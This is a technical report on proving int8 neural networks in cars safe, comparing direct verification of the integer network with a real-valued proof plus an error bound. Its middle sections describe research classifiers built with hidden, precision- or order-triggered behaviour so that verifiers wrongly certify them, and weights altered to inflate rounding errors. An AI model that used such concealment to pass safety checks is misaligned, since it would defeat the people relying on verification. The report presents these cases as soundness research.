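# Proving a Car's Int8 Neural Network Safe: Verifying the Integer Network Itself, or a Real-Valued Model Plus an Error Bound

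## The trained network, the integer network and what has to be proved

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, not just for the inputs that somebody tested. This makes verification attractive for cars, where a network may detect pedestrians, estimate the free space ahead or compute a control command.

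A proof must specify exactly which network it covers, and a car's network has more than one version. Engineers usually train the network with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which approximate real numbers. They then convert it to 8-bit integers (int8), which the car's chip processes faster and with less energy. This conversion, called quantization, slightly changes the network's outputs. A proof about the network in the car must therefore either analyze the integer network directly or analyze the trained network and account for the difference.

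### Why vehicle chips run 8-bit networks

Chip makers build far more capacity for 8-bit arithmetic than for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic into their automotive processors. In its datasheet for the TDA4VH-Q1, a driver-assistance processor, revised in August 2026, Texas Instruments lists up to 32 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the matrix accelerators and 320 billion floating-point operations per second on the vector processors, a hundredth as many. The Orin computer in NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* has a peak rate of 254 trillion int8 operations per second and 5.2 trillion in 32-bit floating point, a ratio of about fifty to one. No real network reaches either chip's peak figures.

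A neural network uses most of its energy multiplying, adding and moving numbers. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for those numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021).

*FALCON* (2026) describes a camera-based driving network on an accelerator that cannot run 32-bit floating point, so the network is deployed in int8 instead, except for the step that transforms the camera view. Using int8 for that step would have cut the network's accuracy score from 31.43 to 22.01, so the designers used 16-bit integers there. An "int8 network" in a vehicle can therefore contain parts that are not int8, and an exact proof has to model the arithmetic those parts actually use.

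Whether int8 makes a network faster depends on the processor. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same image classifier on four processors. Int8 sped it up by 1.83 and 2.11 times on the two that have a dot-product instruction for small integers, and slowed it down by 1.65 and 1.76 times on the two that lack one. Other low-precision formats are also becoming available. NVIDIA's newer Thor computer offers 1,000 trillion int8 operations per second but twice as many in 4-bit floating point, and NVIDIA also lists 8-, 16- and 32-bit floating point for it. A network in one of these floating-point formats would need a different exact model from the one below. Shin still describes int8 conversion after training as the default way to put a network on a device.

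### One int8 layer, step by step

The standard scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. It ties each stored integer q to a real number r by

r = S · (q − Z).

The scale S is the real-valued size of one integer step. The zero-point Z is the integer that represents the real number 0 exactly. Zero must be exact because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros, and an error there would recur at every border.

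A single neuron illustrates the whole procedure. Suppose it has the inputs 1.0 and −0.5, the weights 0.8 and −0.3, and a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) of 0.1. In exact arithmetic the result is 0.8 · 1.0 + (−0.3) · (−0.5) + 0.1 = 1.05.

The chip needs a scale S and a zero-point Z to store the inputs. With S = 0.02 and Z = −28, the 256 integers from −128 to 127 cover the reals from −2.0 to 3.1. Dividing by the scale, rounding and adding the zero-point turns 1.0 into 22 and −0.5 into −53. The weights get a scale of 0.01 and a zero-point of 0, which turns them into 80 and −30. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, the current specification for the company's on-device runtime, requires a zero-point of 0 for weights because any other value would add work to every multiplication. It also allows each output channel of a convolution to have its own weight scale.

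Next comes the multiplication, entirely in integers:

(22 + 28) · 80 + (−53 + 28) · (−30) = 4,750.

One unit of this sum is worth 0.02 · 0.01 = 0.0002, so 4,750 stands for 0.95. The bias uses the same unit and becomes 500, for a total of 5,250, or 1.05. This result is exact only because each number is a whole multiple of its unit. A weight of 0.803 would also have been rounded to 80, making the sum inexact.

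The sum needs a wide register, called the accumulator, because with the zero-point subtracted, a single product can reach 255 · 127 = 32,385, which almost fills a signed 16-bit number. A signed 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of more than 66,000 such products. As long as it does not overflow, the sum is exact and does not depend on the order of the additions. Floating-point sums can depend on that order, so the integer network is easier to reason about in this respect.

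The following layer expects 8-bit inputs, so the chip has to bring 5,250 back to 8 bits. This step is requantization: rescaling, rounding and clamping the wide sum. Say the output has a scale of 0.016 and a zero-point of −128. The rescaling factor is then

M = (input scale · weight scale) / output scale = 0.0002 / 0.016 = 0.0125.

M is a fraction, and integer hardware cannot multiply by a fraction, so Jacob and colleagues write it as a number between 0.5 and 1 multiplied by a power of two, here 0.8 · 2⁻⁶. The converter stores 0.8 as the whole number nearest to 0.8 · 2³¹, which is 1,717,986,918. The chip multiplies by that integer and then shifts the bits to the right, with rounding. The result is 5,250 · 0.0125 = 65.625, rounded to 66. Adding the zero-point gives −62, which represents 66 · 0.016 = 1.056. The exact answer is 1.05. Implementations differ in how they round, which a later section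 covers.

The last operation is clamping, which changes any result below −128 to −128 and any result above 127 to 127. In this example, the lower clamp also serves as the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Here the integer −128 represents exactly 0, so clamping turns every negative sum into 0 without a separate instruction.

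The upper clamp, which cuts off everything above 4.08 in the example, has no counterpart in an ordinary ReLU. Nagel and colleagues distinguish rounding error from clipping error. Rounding error is at most half a scale step, 0.008 here. Clipping error grows with the distance by which a value overshoots the range, so it has no fixed limit. A larger scale widens the range and reduces clipping, but makes the rounding coarser. To bound the total error, one must prove either that no value in the layer leaves the range or how far outside it the values can go.

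### Three functions from one set of weights

The same trained weights define at least three mathematical functions. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, call these functions interpretations of the network and insist that a statement about "the network" is ambiguous unless it specifies which interpretation it means.

The real-valued model, written f, computes every sum and product exactly. No chip runs it, but most verification tools analyse it because a ReLU network in exact arithmetic consists of linear pieces, and efficient methods exist for linear constraints.

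Engineers train and test the floating-point version, f₃₂. It rounds to about seven significant digits after each operation, and its result can depend on the order of the additions. The difference from f is usually tiny but not zero.

The integer network, g, takes vectors of integers as its input, and every rounding and clamping step belongs to its definition. In the notation of Henzinger and colleagues, one neuron of g computes

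- a sum, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b
- a rounded rescaling, t = round(s · 2⁻ᵏ)
- a clamped output, y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, t)).

This layer is simpler than the one in Google's scheme because its rescaling factor is a power of two, which hardware can apply with a bit shift alone, and it has no zero-points. The example network below is simplified in the same way. Results on such networks carry over qualitatively to production int8, but a verification tool for production int8 also has to model the multiplication by M.

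A floating-point simulation of the integer network is a different function from g, though the two are easy to confuse. During development, engineers often imitate quantization on ordinary hardware by rounding floating-point values to the integer grid, and Jacob and colleagues train their networks this way so that the weights adapt to the rounding. The simulation approximates g closely, but a proof about it would not be a proof about g.

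*FALCON* compared f₃₂ and g on a driving network. The int8 features had a cosine similarity of 0.873 with the floating-point features, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The physical board and a simulation on an ordinary processor produced the same value to five digits, which is good evidence that the loss came from quantization and not from the chip. It does not establish that the board and the simulation agree in every bit, because an average over many features can hide individual differences.

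Even g is a mathematical object, while the car runs a deployed artifact, which is a compiled file and its runtime on a particular chip. A toolchain, consisting of a converter, compiler, kernel library and runtime, turns the trained model into something executable. Google warns that hardware makers may depart slightly from its specification and that the results are then not bit-exact, meaning they don't agree in every output bit. Both routes in this report lead to a statement about g, so applying that statement to the artifact requires separate evidence.

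### Properties, soundness and completeness

A property has two parts: a set X of inputs, and a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in X. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form as a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

A verifier tries to find a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q, or to establish that none exists.

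The property that researchers study most is local robustness. It requires that small changes to one particular input x₀ cause only small changes to the output:

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

Here r limits how much the input can change, for instance in the brightness of each pixel, and δ is the largest change in the output that the engineer will tolerate. For a classifier, the condition is more often that the predicted class stays the same, so that a stop sign is still classified as a stop sign under slight noise.

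An even simpler property is an output limit, which requires f(x) ≤ T for every x in X, where T might be the largest steering correction that the rest of the vehicle can handle safely. Engineers can also write conditions for specific situations. For example, the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, contains networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

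Choosing X is hard because nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images that a car's camera may record. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. A proof of local robustness around ten thousand images covers only those ten thousand regions and leaves out the road scenes between them.

The set X also differs between the two models, since it is normally a continuous box with infinitely many points for the real-valued model but is finite for the integer network. In principle, a computer could try every input to the integer network, but this works only for toy examples. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grayscale image may stay the same or go up or down by one step, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

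A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its scope. A safety argument requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only means that the verifier will fail to prove some true properties.

Incompleteness usually comes from deliberate simplification. Interval analysis, for example, tracks only each quantity's lowest and highest possible values. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval analysis treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. This range is safe because it contains the true value, but it may be too wide to prove anything useful.

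*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), a tool that compares a network with its quantized version, combines both kinds of method. It first runs a fast analysis of ranges, which returns either "Proved" or "Unknown". If the result is "Unknown", the tool translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This second stage is sound and complete but much slower. Completeness guarantees an answer only if time is unlimited, so a complete verifier can still run for days without one.

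Soundness, too, refers to a particular function. A tool that is sound for f can correctly prove a property of f that is false for g.

### The example network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to calculate by hand, and this report uses the same network for its calculations throughout. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons with ReLU activation, one output and no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights (1.2, −0.2), the second has (−0.7, 0.8), and the output neuron has (0.3, 0.7).

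The integer version stores each weight as a whole number of quarters, so multiplying the weights by 4 and rounding gives (5, −1), (−3, 3) and (1, 3). The inputs are integers from 0 to 15, and an input of q stands for the real number q/15. The hidden values are also integers from 0 to 15, in units of 1/4. All these numbers use 4 bits instead of 8, which makes the errors large enough to see. The steps are the same as in the int8 layer above, with zero-points of 0 and a rescaling factor of 1/16.

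Now take the integer input (9, 6), which stands for the real input (0.6, 0.4).

| Step | Real-valued model f | Integer network g |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.6, 0.4) | (9, 6) |
| Sum, first hidden neuron | 1.2 · 0.6 − 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.64 | 5 · 9 − 1 · 6 = 39 |
| Sum, second hidden neuron | −0.7 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.4 = −0.10 | −3 · 9 + 3 · 6 = −9 |
| Rescaling and rounding | none | 39/16 ≈ 2.44 → 2 and −9/16 ≈ −0.56 → −1 |
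| ReLU or clamp | 0.64 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Output | 0.3 · 0.64 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.192 | (1 · 2 + 3 · 0)/16 = 0.125 |

The output sum of 2 is in units of 1/16, because each of its terms is the product of two numbers in units of 1/4, so the integer network's output is 2/16, or 0.125. The floating-point version f₃₂ would produce a number within one ten-millionth of the correct value, 0.192. The integer network's error is 0.067, about a third of the correct value.

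The deviation of 0.067 has four sources, and a proof has to cover each of them. The network divides its inputs by 15 to get real numbers, but the integer layer shifts by four bits, which divides by 16. That mismatch alone lowers the output from 0.192 to 0.180. Rounding the hidden weights to quarters raises it to 0.183. The largest loss comes from requantization in the first hidden neuron, which turns 2.44 quarters into 2 and lowers the output to 0.150. Changing the output weight from 0.3 to 0.25 then lowers it to 0.125. At this input, rounding the hidden weights partly cancels the other three errors. At another input the errors might cancel more, or not at all, so a calculation at one point cannot replace a bound on the deviation over the whole set X.

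### The two routes

Suppose the property is that the output stays within a limit T for every integer input in a set X. Let x(q) be the real input that the integer input q represents. For example, if q = (9, 6), then x(q) = (0.6, 0.4). The outputs of f and g are expressed in the same real units.

The direct route proves the property of the integer network itself:

g(q) ≤ T for every q in X.

The error-bound route proves a stricter limit for the real-valued model, together with a quantization error bound ε, an upper limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs:

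f(x(q)) ≤ T − ε and |g(q) − f(x(q))| ≤ ε for every q in X,

from which g(q) ≤ T follows by addition.

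## Why a proof about the trained network does not carry over by itself

Without the bound ε used in the error-bound route, a proof about the real-valued model f establishes nothing about the integer network g, even if quantization reduces accuracy only slightly, as it usually does.

The example network shows this. The property is that the output is at least 0.15 for all nine pairs of integer inputs within one step of (9, 6), where the first value is 8, 9 or 10 and the second is 5, 6 or 7.

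For f, the proof takes two lines. The second hidden neuron's sum, −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂, is never positive on these inputs, so the ReLU turns it into 0 and the output is simply

f(x) = 0.3 · (1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) = 0.36x₁ − 0.06x₂.

This is smallest at the integer input (8, 7), where x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, and the output is 0.36 · 8/15 − 0.06 · 7/15 = 0.164. The property is therefore true of f, and it also holds for all real inputs between the nine points.

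The integer network gives different numbers. Each cell below shows the output of f, then the output of g.

| | Second input 5 | Second input 6 | Second input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input 8 | 0.172; 0.125 | 0.168; 0.125 | 0.164; 0.125 |
| First input 9 | 0.196; 0.125 or 0.1875 | 0.192; 0.125 | 0.188; 0.125 |
| First input 10 | 0.220; 0.1875 | 0.216; 0.1875 | 0.212; 0.1875 |

At (9, 5) the first hidden sum is 40, and 40/16 = 2.5 is halfway between two integers, so the output depends on how the chip rounds ties. At five of the other eight inputs, g returns 0.125 and violates the property. The proof about f left a margin of only 0.014, but f and g differ by 0.067 at (9, 6).

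The same nine inputs also produce the opposite error. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 0.2. Then f violates it whenever the first input is 10, but g satisfies it everywhere, because its largest output is 0.1875.

The same reasoning applies with eight bits, although the errors are smaller. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), formal guarantees can be invalid because current tools assume real arithmetic, while actual implementations use finite-width arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap, and part of it is unrelated to quantization. Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. Converting a trained network to ONNX is largely manual and unverified, and the file does not specify the order of the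 arithmetic operations.

### Robustness can come and go as bits are added

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, that a property of f can fail for g even when g uses many bits, and that a property that holds for g at one number of bits can fail at a higher number. This happens because rounding does not approach the true value from one side. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 when rounded to the nearest half, 1/4 to the nearest quarter, and 3/8 to the nearest eighth.

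Their example network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One path multiplies the input by 1/2, then multiplies by −1 and adds 1, then multiplies by 3/2. After each multiplication, the integer version cuts off any digits that do not fit. For an input of 3/2, the exact values along the path are 3/4, 1/4 and 3/8.

- With three fractional bits (steps of 1/8), all of these values fit, and the output is 3/8.
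- With two bits (steps of 1/4), the last value does not fit, and the output drops to 1/4.
- With one bit (steps of 1/2), the first value is already cut to 1/2. The next is then 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the output is 1/2.

So the output goes from too high to too low to exactly right. The predicted class depends on which of the two outputs is larger, so it can also switch back and forth. For inputs within 1 of 3/2, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For inputs within 2 of 9/2, it is robust with two bits but not with one or three.

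Giacobbe and colleagues designed that network to make the point, then looked for the same effect in an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The classifier has 890 neurons, counting its 784 input pixels. They trained it in floating point and quantized it to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits. For each of the first 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by one brightness step, or two for the last 100 of these images, could change the predicted digit. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, to check f, and an exact method based on an SMT solver, which the next section explains, to check each integer network.

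All the checks finished for 244 images. Reluplex found f robust on 223 of them and vulnerable on 21, meaning that some permitted change altered the predicted digit. The integer networks did not always agree:

| Bits | f robust, g vulnerable | f vulnerable, g robust | Both vulnerable, but the attack on f fails on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 8 | 1 of 13 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 1 of 17 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 of 20 |
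| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 20 |

At 8 bits, 7 of the 223 robustness properties proved for f (about 3%) were false for g. At 6 bits, more than a quarter were. The 10-bit network was also robust on 223 images, but not the same ones as f, so comparing the totals would have hidden the difference. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8.

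The figure for a car's network could be higher or lower than 3%. This 8-bit version used a single step size of 1/16 for all its weights and hidden values, and it cut off fractions instead of rounding to the nearest step. Production int8 networks use a separate scale for each layer or channel, which usually makes the steps finer, but they also have many more layers in which errors can build up.

Quantization can affect fairness as well as robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' math scores and computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differ only in gender. That difference was 15 points with 9 or 10 bits, 16 with 8 bits and 22 with 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. The 9-bit network would therefore meet a requirement of "at most 15 points" that the 8-bit one would violate, and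 ordinary testing would not reveal the violation.

### Counterexamples to verified floating-point networks

The floating-point version f₃₂ is much closer to f than any int8 network is, but it can also violate a property that a verifier has proved. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this on two networks they had trained to resist small changes to the input, one for classifying MNIST digits and one for classifying small color photographs from CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into a MILP.

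They started with 32 images from each collection, all of which MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, aiming for a point where reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make it fail. The solver also supplied the permitted variation of each image that came closest to changing the class. Tiny random changes to that variation, still within the permitted limits, sometimes changed the class in the real software.

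Jia and Rinard tried this on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82. The same proof could therefore be false for one implementation while they found no counterexample for another.

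CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better in this test. It overestimates the range of possible outputs, and it proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. The overestimation acted as an unplanned safety margin, but that margin has no guaranteed size, and Jia and Rinard also built a network on which CROWN's proof was false.

MIPVerify itself computes in floating point, so some of these failures may come from rounding inside the tool, a problem that a later section covers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, removed this ambiguity by testing a certifier that computes in exact fractions and is itself formally verified. It certifies an image as robust if, for every other class,

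lead of the predicted class > L · r,

where r is the permitted change to the input and L is a limit on how quickly the lead can shrink as the input changes. L is usually an overestimate, so it might be expected to absorb the rounding in f₃₂.

A proof about the real-valued network does not always hold for the network that runs on the computer. Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three ordinary image classifiers, but only for extremely small input changes, with r between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit floating point, the same classifiers had counterexamples at r between about 4 · 10⁻⁴ and 9 · 10⁻³, thousands of times larger. In 64-bit floating point, counterexamples appeared only below 10⁻¹⁴. Coarser arithmetic therefore makes real-valued certificates fail at larger and more realistic input changes, though Murray did not test int8.

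### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) introduced the terms "theoretically sound" and "practically sound" for verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of f. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the network can produce in the environment where it runs, which includes the hardware, software library and number format.

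Theoretical soundness provably does not imply practical soundness, even for verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, so bounds computed for one order do not necessarily cover another, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. If the order is fixed and the verifier follows it, interval analysis is practically sound.

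To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues added hidden behavior to an MNIST classifier. The classifier is 98.11% accurate in some environments, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in others. In some versions the trigger is the precision of the arithmetic, and in others it is the order of the additions. With one of the order-dependent networks, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched the behavior on or off in some environments.

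They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should not have certified any of those images.

- Precision: all ten configurations failed on a network that misbehaves at a different precision from the one the verifier used.
- Order, easiest version: all ten passed.
- Order, intermediate version: DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN failed.
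- Order, hardest version: all ten failed. The hidden behavior of this network did not appear in any of the eight environments that the researchers tried, so the danger here is a possible order of additions and not one that they observed.

With int8, the order of additions does not affect the result as long as the accumulator does not overflow. Szász and colleagues also suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is bounded, could make verification sound in practice. But f and g differ in the precision of their arithmetic, and no verifier in the study handled a change of precision.

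### Counterexamples that the deployed network does not share

The deployed network may correctly handle an input on which f violates the property, as the table of MNIST results showed for 8-bit integers.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, found the same thing in 32-bit floating point. They took small networks from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, translated them into C code and ran the competitors' counterexamples on that code. For 2 of 208 properties that the tools had disproved, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C code. One was a property of a robot-navigation network, with five counterexamples, and the other was a property of a network that models an oscillator, with six. Manino and colleagues dropped both properties from their benchmark rather than relabel them as true,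 because the C code might still violate them on some other input.

A false counterexample is less dangerous than a false proof. It may lead engineers to retrain or reject a network that would have worked, but they can catch the error by running the deployed network once on the counterexample. For an int8 network, they first have to round the counterexample to an integer input and check that the rounded input is still in the set X.

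A single run cannot confirm a proof, so Manino and colleagues had to accept the competitors' "safe" verdicts without checking them. Their result of 2 in 208 therefore does not measure how often a proof about f fails in the C code.

### Which failures were built on purpose

An engineer could object that these failures are contrived, since several of the networks exist only to mislead a verifier. That is true of every network with hidden behavior in the study by Szász and colleagues, of the network Jia and Rinard built against CROWN, and of the small example by Giacobbe and colleagues.

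In a further experiment, Murray altered the weights of the three image classifiers so that they computed almost the same function in exact arithmetic but with far larger rounding errors, about a million times larger for MNIST. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual limit of r = 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. For the altered versions of the other two classifiers, the search found counterexamples to 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These results matter when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. They do not show how often honest training leads to false proofs.

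For ordinary networks in 32-bit floating point, the objection is largely right. Murray searched the three unaltered classifiers for counterexamples at the usual values of r and found none for any certified test image. Jia and Rinard used networks with ordinary weights, but to find counterexamples they had to move the images to the very edge of what the verifier could prove. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted five public models with four widely used toolchains, and none of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed any decision on the test inputs.

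Properties with no margin are an exception. They can fail even for functions that nobody designed to mislead a verifier. SoftSign, a common activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit floating point. Manino and colleagues give an example in which an input of 15 produces 0.9375 and a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, produces 0.93749994.

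A proof about the real-valued network still holds for the network as computed if the proof's margin is larger than the deviation between their outputs. In ordinary 32-bit networks, that deviation is tiny. Murray points out that the certifier never checks that the margin is larger, so the certificates hold only because the arithmetic happens to be precise enough.

A proof about the trained network often does not hold after conversion to 8-bit integers. The seven false proofs in the study by Giacobbe and colleagues involved an ordinary classifier and the first images of the test set, which nobody had selected or adjusted. Rane found that conversion frequently changed the decisions of much larger models too. Four int8 conversions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the small transformer DeiT, kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original but changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of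 the decisions on 7,854 images. One conversion of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points.

Rane counted changed decisions, not false proofs. If g assigns a different class to the image x₀ itself, a proof that the class stays the same around x₀ is false for g. However, most of the changed decisions were on images where the original model's two most likely classes were close together. For DeiT, 84% were in the tenth of the images where those classes were closest. A verifier would often be unable to prove robustness around such images, so false proofs are probably rarer than changed decisions.

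## The case for verifying the integer network itself

In the false proofs of the previous section, the verifier analysed a different function from the one the computer ran. Verifying the integer network itself removes the part of this mismatch caused by quantization, because the real-valued model f does not appear in the proof.

On the nine integer inputs around (9, 6), f always outputs at least 0.15, but g sometimes outputs less. Suppose the vehicle can tolerate a lower limit, so the property to prove is that the output is at least 0.12. A direct proof can compute g for each of the nine inputs. The second hidden neuron's sum, −3q₁ + 3q₂, lies between −15 and −3, so it always becomes 0 after rounding and clamping, and only the first hidden neuron affects the output. Each cell below shows the first neuron's sum, 5q₁ − q₂, and its value after dividing by 16 and rounding.

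| | Second input 5 | Second input 6 | Second input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input 8 | 35 → 2 | 34 → 2 | 33 → 2 |
| First input 9 | 40 → 2 or 3 | 39 → 2 | 38 → 2 |
| First input 10 | 45 → 3 | 44 → 3 | 43 → 3 |

The network's output is the rounded value divided by 16, so it is either 0.125 or 0.1875. Both are above 0.12, which proves the property whichever way the chip rounds the tie at (9, 5).

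### What the direct route gains

First, verifying the integer network itself gives up no safety margin. The error-bound route cannot prove the same property with one ε for all nine inputs. The two networks differ by 0.067 at (9, 6), so ε must be at least 0.067, and f would have to stay above 0.12 + 0.067 = 0.187. But f falls to 0.164 at (8, 7). A better method for calculating ε would not help, because 0.067 is the actual difference.

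Splitting the inputs into groups, each with its own ε, can make the proof work, but three groups, one for each value of the first input, are still too few. Where the first input is 8, f falls to 0.164 and the networks differ by up to 0.047, so g is only guaranteed to be at least 0.117. Eight-bit networks have smaller errors than this 4-bit one, so they lose less margin, but the proof can still fail for a property that g satisfies only narrowly.

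The second advantage is that engineers can test counterexamples on the chip. If the limit is 0.15, a direct verifier returns an input such as (9, 6), which is already a pair of integers in the set X, so an engineer can feed it to the chip and check whether the output is 0.125. If it is, the network violates the property; otherwise, the verifier's model of the chip is wrong. A counterexample for f, by contrast, can be a false alarm, as the previous section showed.

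Verifying the integer network directly can also cover overflow. Two products of 32,385, the largest possible in the int8 layer described earlier, add up to 64,770. In a signed 16-bit accumulator, this sum would wrap around to −766. The real-valued model has no registers, so it cannot overflow this way. An exact model of g can include the wrap-around, or the verifier can prove that no sum leaves the accumulator's range.

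### How a solver avoids trying every input

Trying every input is not feasible for images, so solvers assume that the property is false and work out what would follow.

One property to verify is that the example network's output never exceeds 0.6 for any of its 16 · 16 = 256 inputs. The output is (h₁ + 3h₂)/16, where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden values. A violation would need h₁ + 3h₂ to be at least 10.

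- The first hidden sum, 5q₁ − q₂, is at most 75, so h₁ is at most 5. Then h₂ must be at least 2.
- For h₂ to reach 2, the sum 3(q₂ − q₁) must be at least 24, so q₂ must exceed q₁ by 8 or more. Since q₂ is at most 15, q₁ is at most 7. The first hidden sum is then at most 20, which makes h₁ at most 1.
- With h₁ at most 1, h₂ must be 3. This requires q₂ to exceed q₁ by at least 14, so q₁ is at most 1. The first hidden sum is now negative, h₁ is 0, and the total is 9 instead of 10.

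No input can violate the property, and proving this did not require evaluating the network. A solver combines steps like these with trial and error. It guesses a value, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

### Writing a layer as operations on bits

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, can reason directly about bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. This suits an integer network, because each line of a layer's definition becomes one constraint. The weighted sum becomes multiplications and additions of bit-vectors. The rescaling becomes a right shift, which drops the lowest bits and so rounds down. The clamp becomes a nested conditional that returns 0 if the value is negative, the maximum if the value exceeds it, and the value itself otherwise.

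The formula also contains the condition on the inputs and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, they are a counterexample. If it shows that the formula is unsatisfiable, the property is proved.

Giacobbe and colleagues used this kind of encoding for the comparisons in the previous section. It quickly becomes slow because the solver may have to translate every multiplication into a circuit of logic gates. They found that removing one bit from every variable halved the running time on average. Henzinger and colleagues improved the encoding in three ways.

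The verification began with an interval analysis of the integer network, which gave the ranges needed to remove branches of the clamp that no permitted input can reach. For the nine inputs of the example, the first hidden value stays between 2 and 3, so its clamp has no effect and can be removed. The second hidden value is always 0, so the whole neuron can be removed. The remaining formula has one rounding step and no branches.

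The second simplification concerns the width of the accumulator. The product of two k-bit numbers has 2k bits, and a sum of n such products needs

2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits

to be safe from overflow. For 8-bit numbers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is 16 + 9.6 + 1 = 26.6, or 27 bits after rounding up. That fits in the usual 32-bit accumulator, but the formula assumes the worst possible inputs and weights. If interval analysis has shown that a sum lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, then

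1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1) bits

are enough. In the example network the general formula gives 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 bits for each hidden sum. For the nine inputs, the first sum lies between 33 and 45, so 7 bits are enough. The narrower variables do not change any result, but they give the solver a smaller circuit to search.

The third simplification reuses multiplications. If all 8-bit values are equally likely, two connections leaving the same neuron have about a 0.4% chance of having the same weight. Many other weights have related bit patterns. If the network uses both 3x and 6x, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x.

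Henzinger and colleagues tested these ideas on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. It has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They checked local robustness, with a radius that limited how many integer steps each pixel could change. As a baseline, they ran the older encoding in the same SMT solver with two engines, CaDiCaL and Lingeling. A case counts as solved if the solver proved the property or found a counterexample.

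| Radius | Cases checked | Solved with the simplifications | Baseline with CaDiCaL | Baseline with Lingeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 63 |
| 2 | 99 | 94 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | 71 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 97 | 54 | 1 | 0 |

The median time for a solved case fell from 2,798 seconds with the better baseline to 5 seconds with the new encoding. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format, the new encoding solved 76 of about 87 cases at radius 1 but only 18 of about 44 at radius 4.

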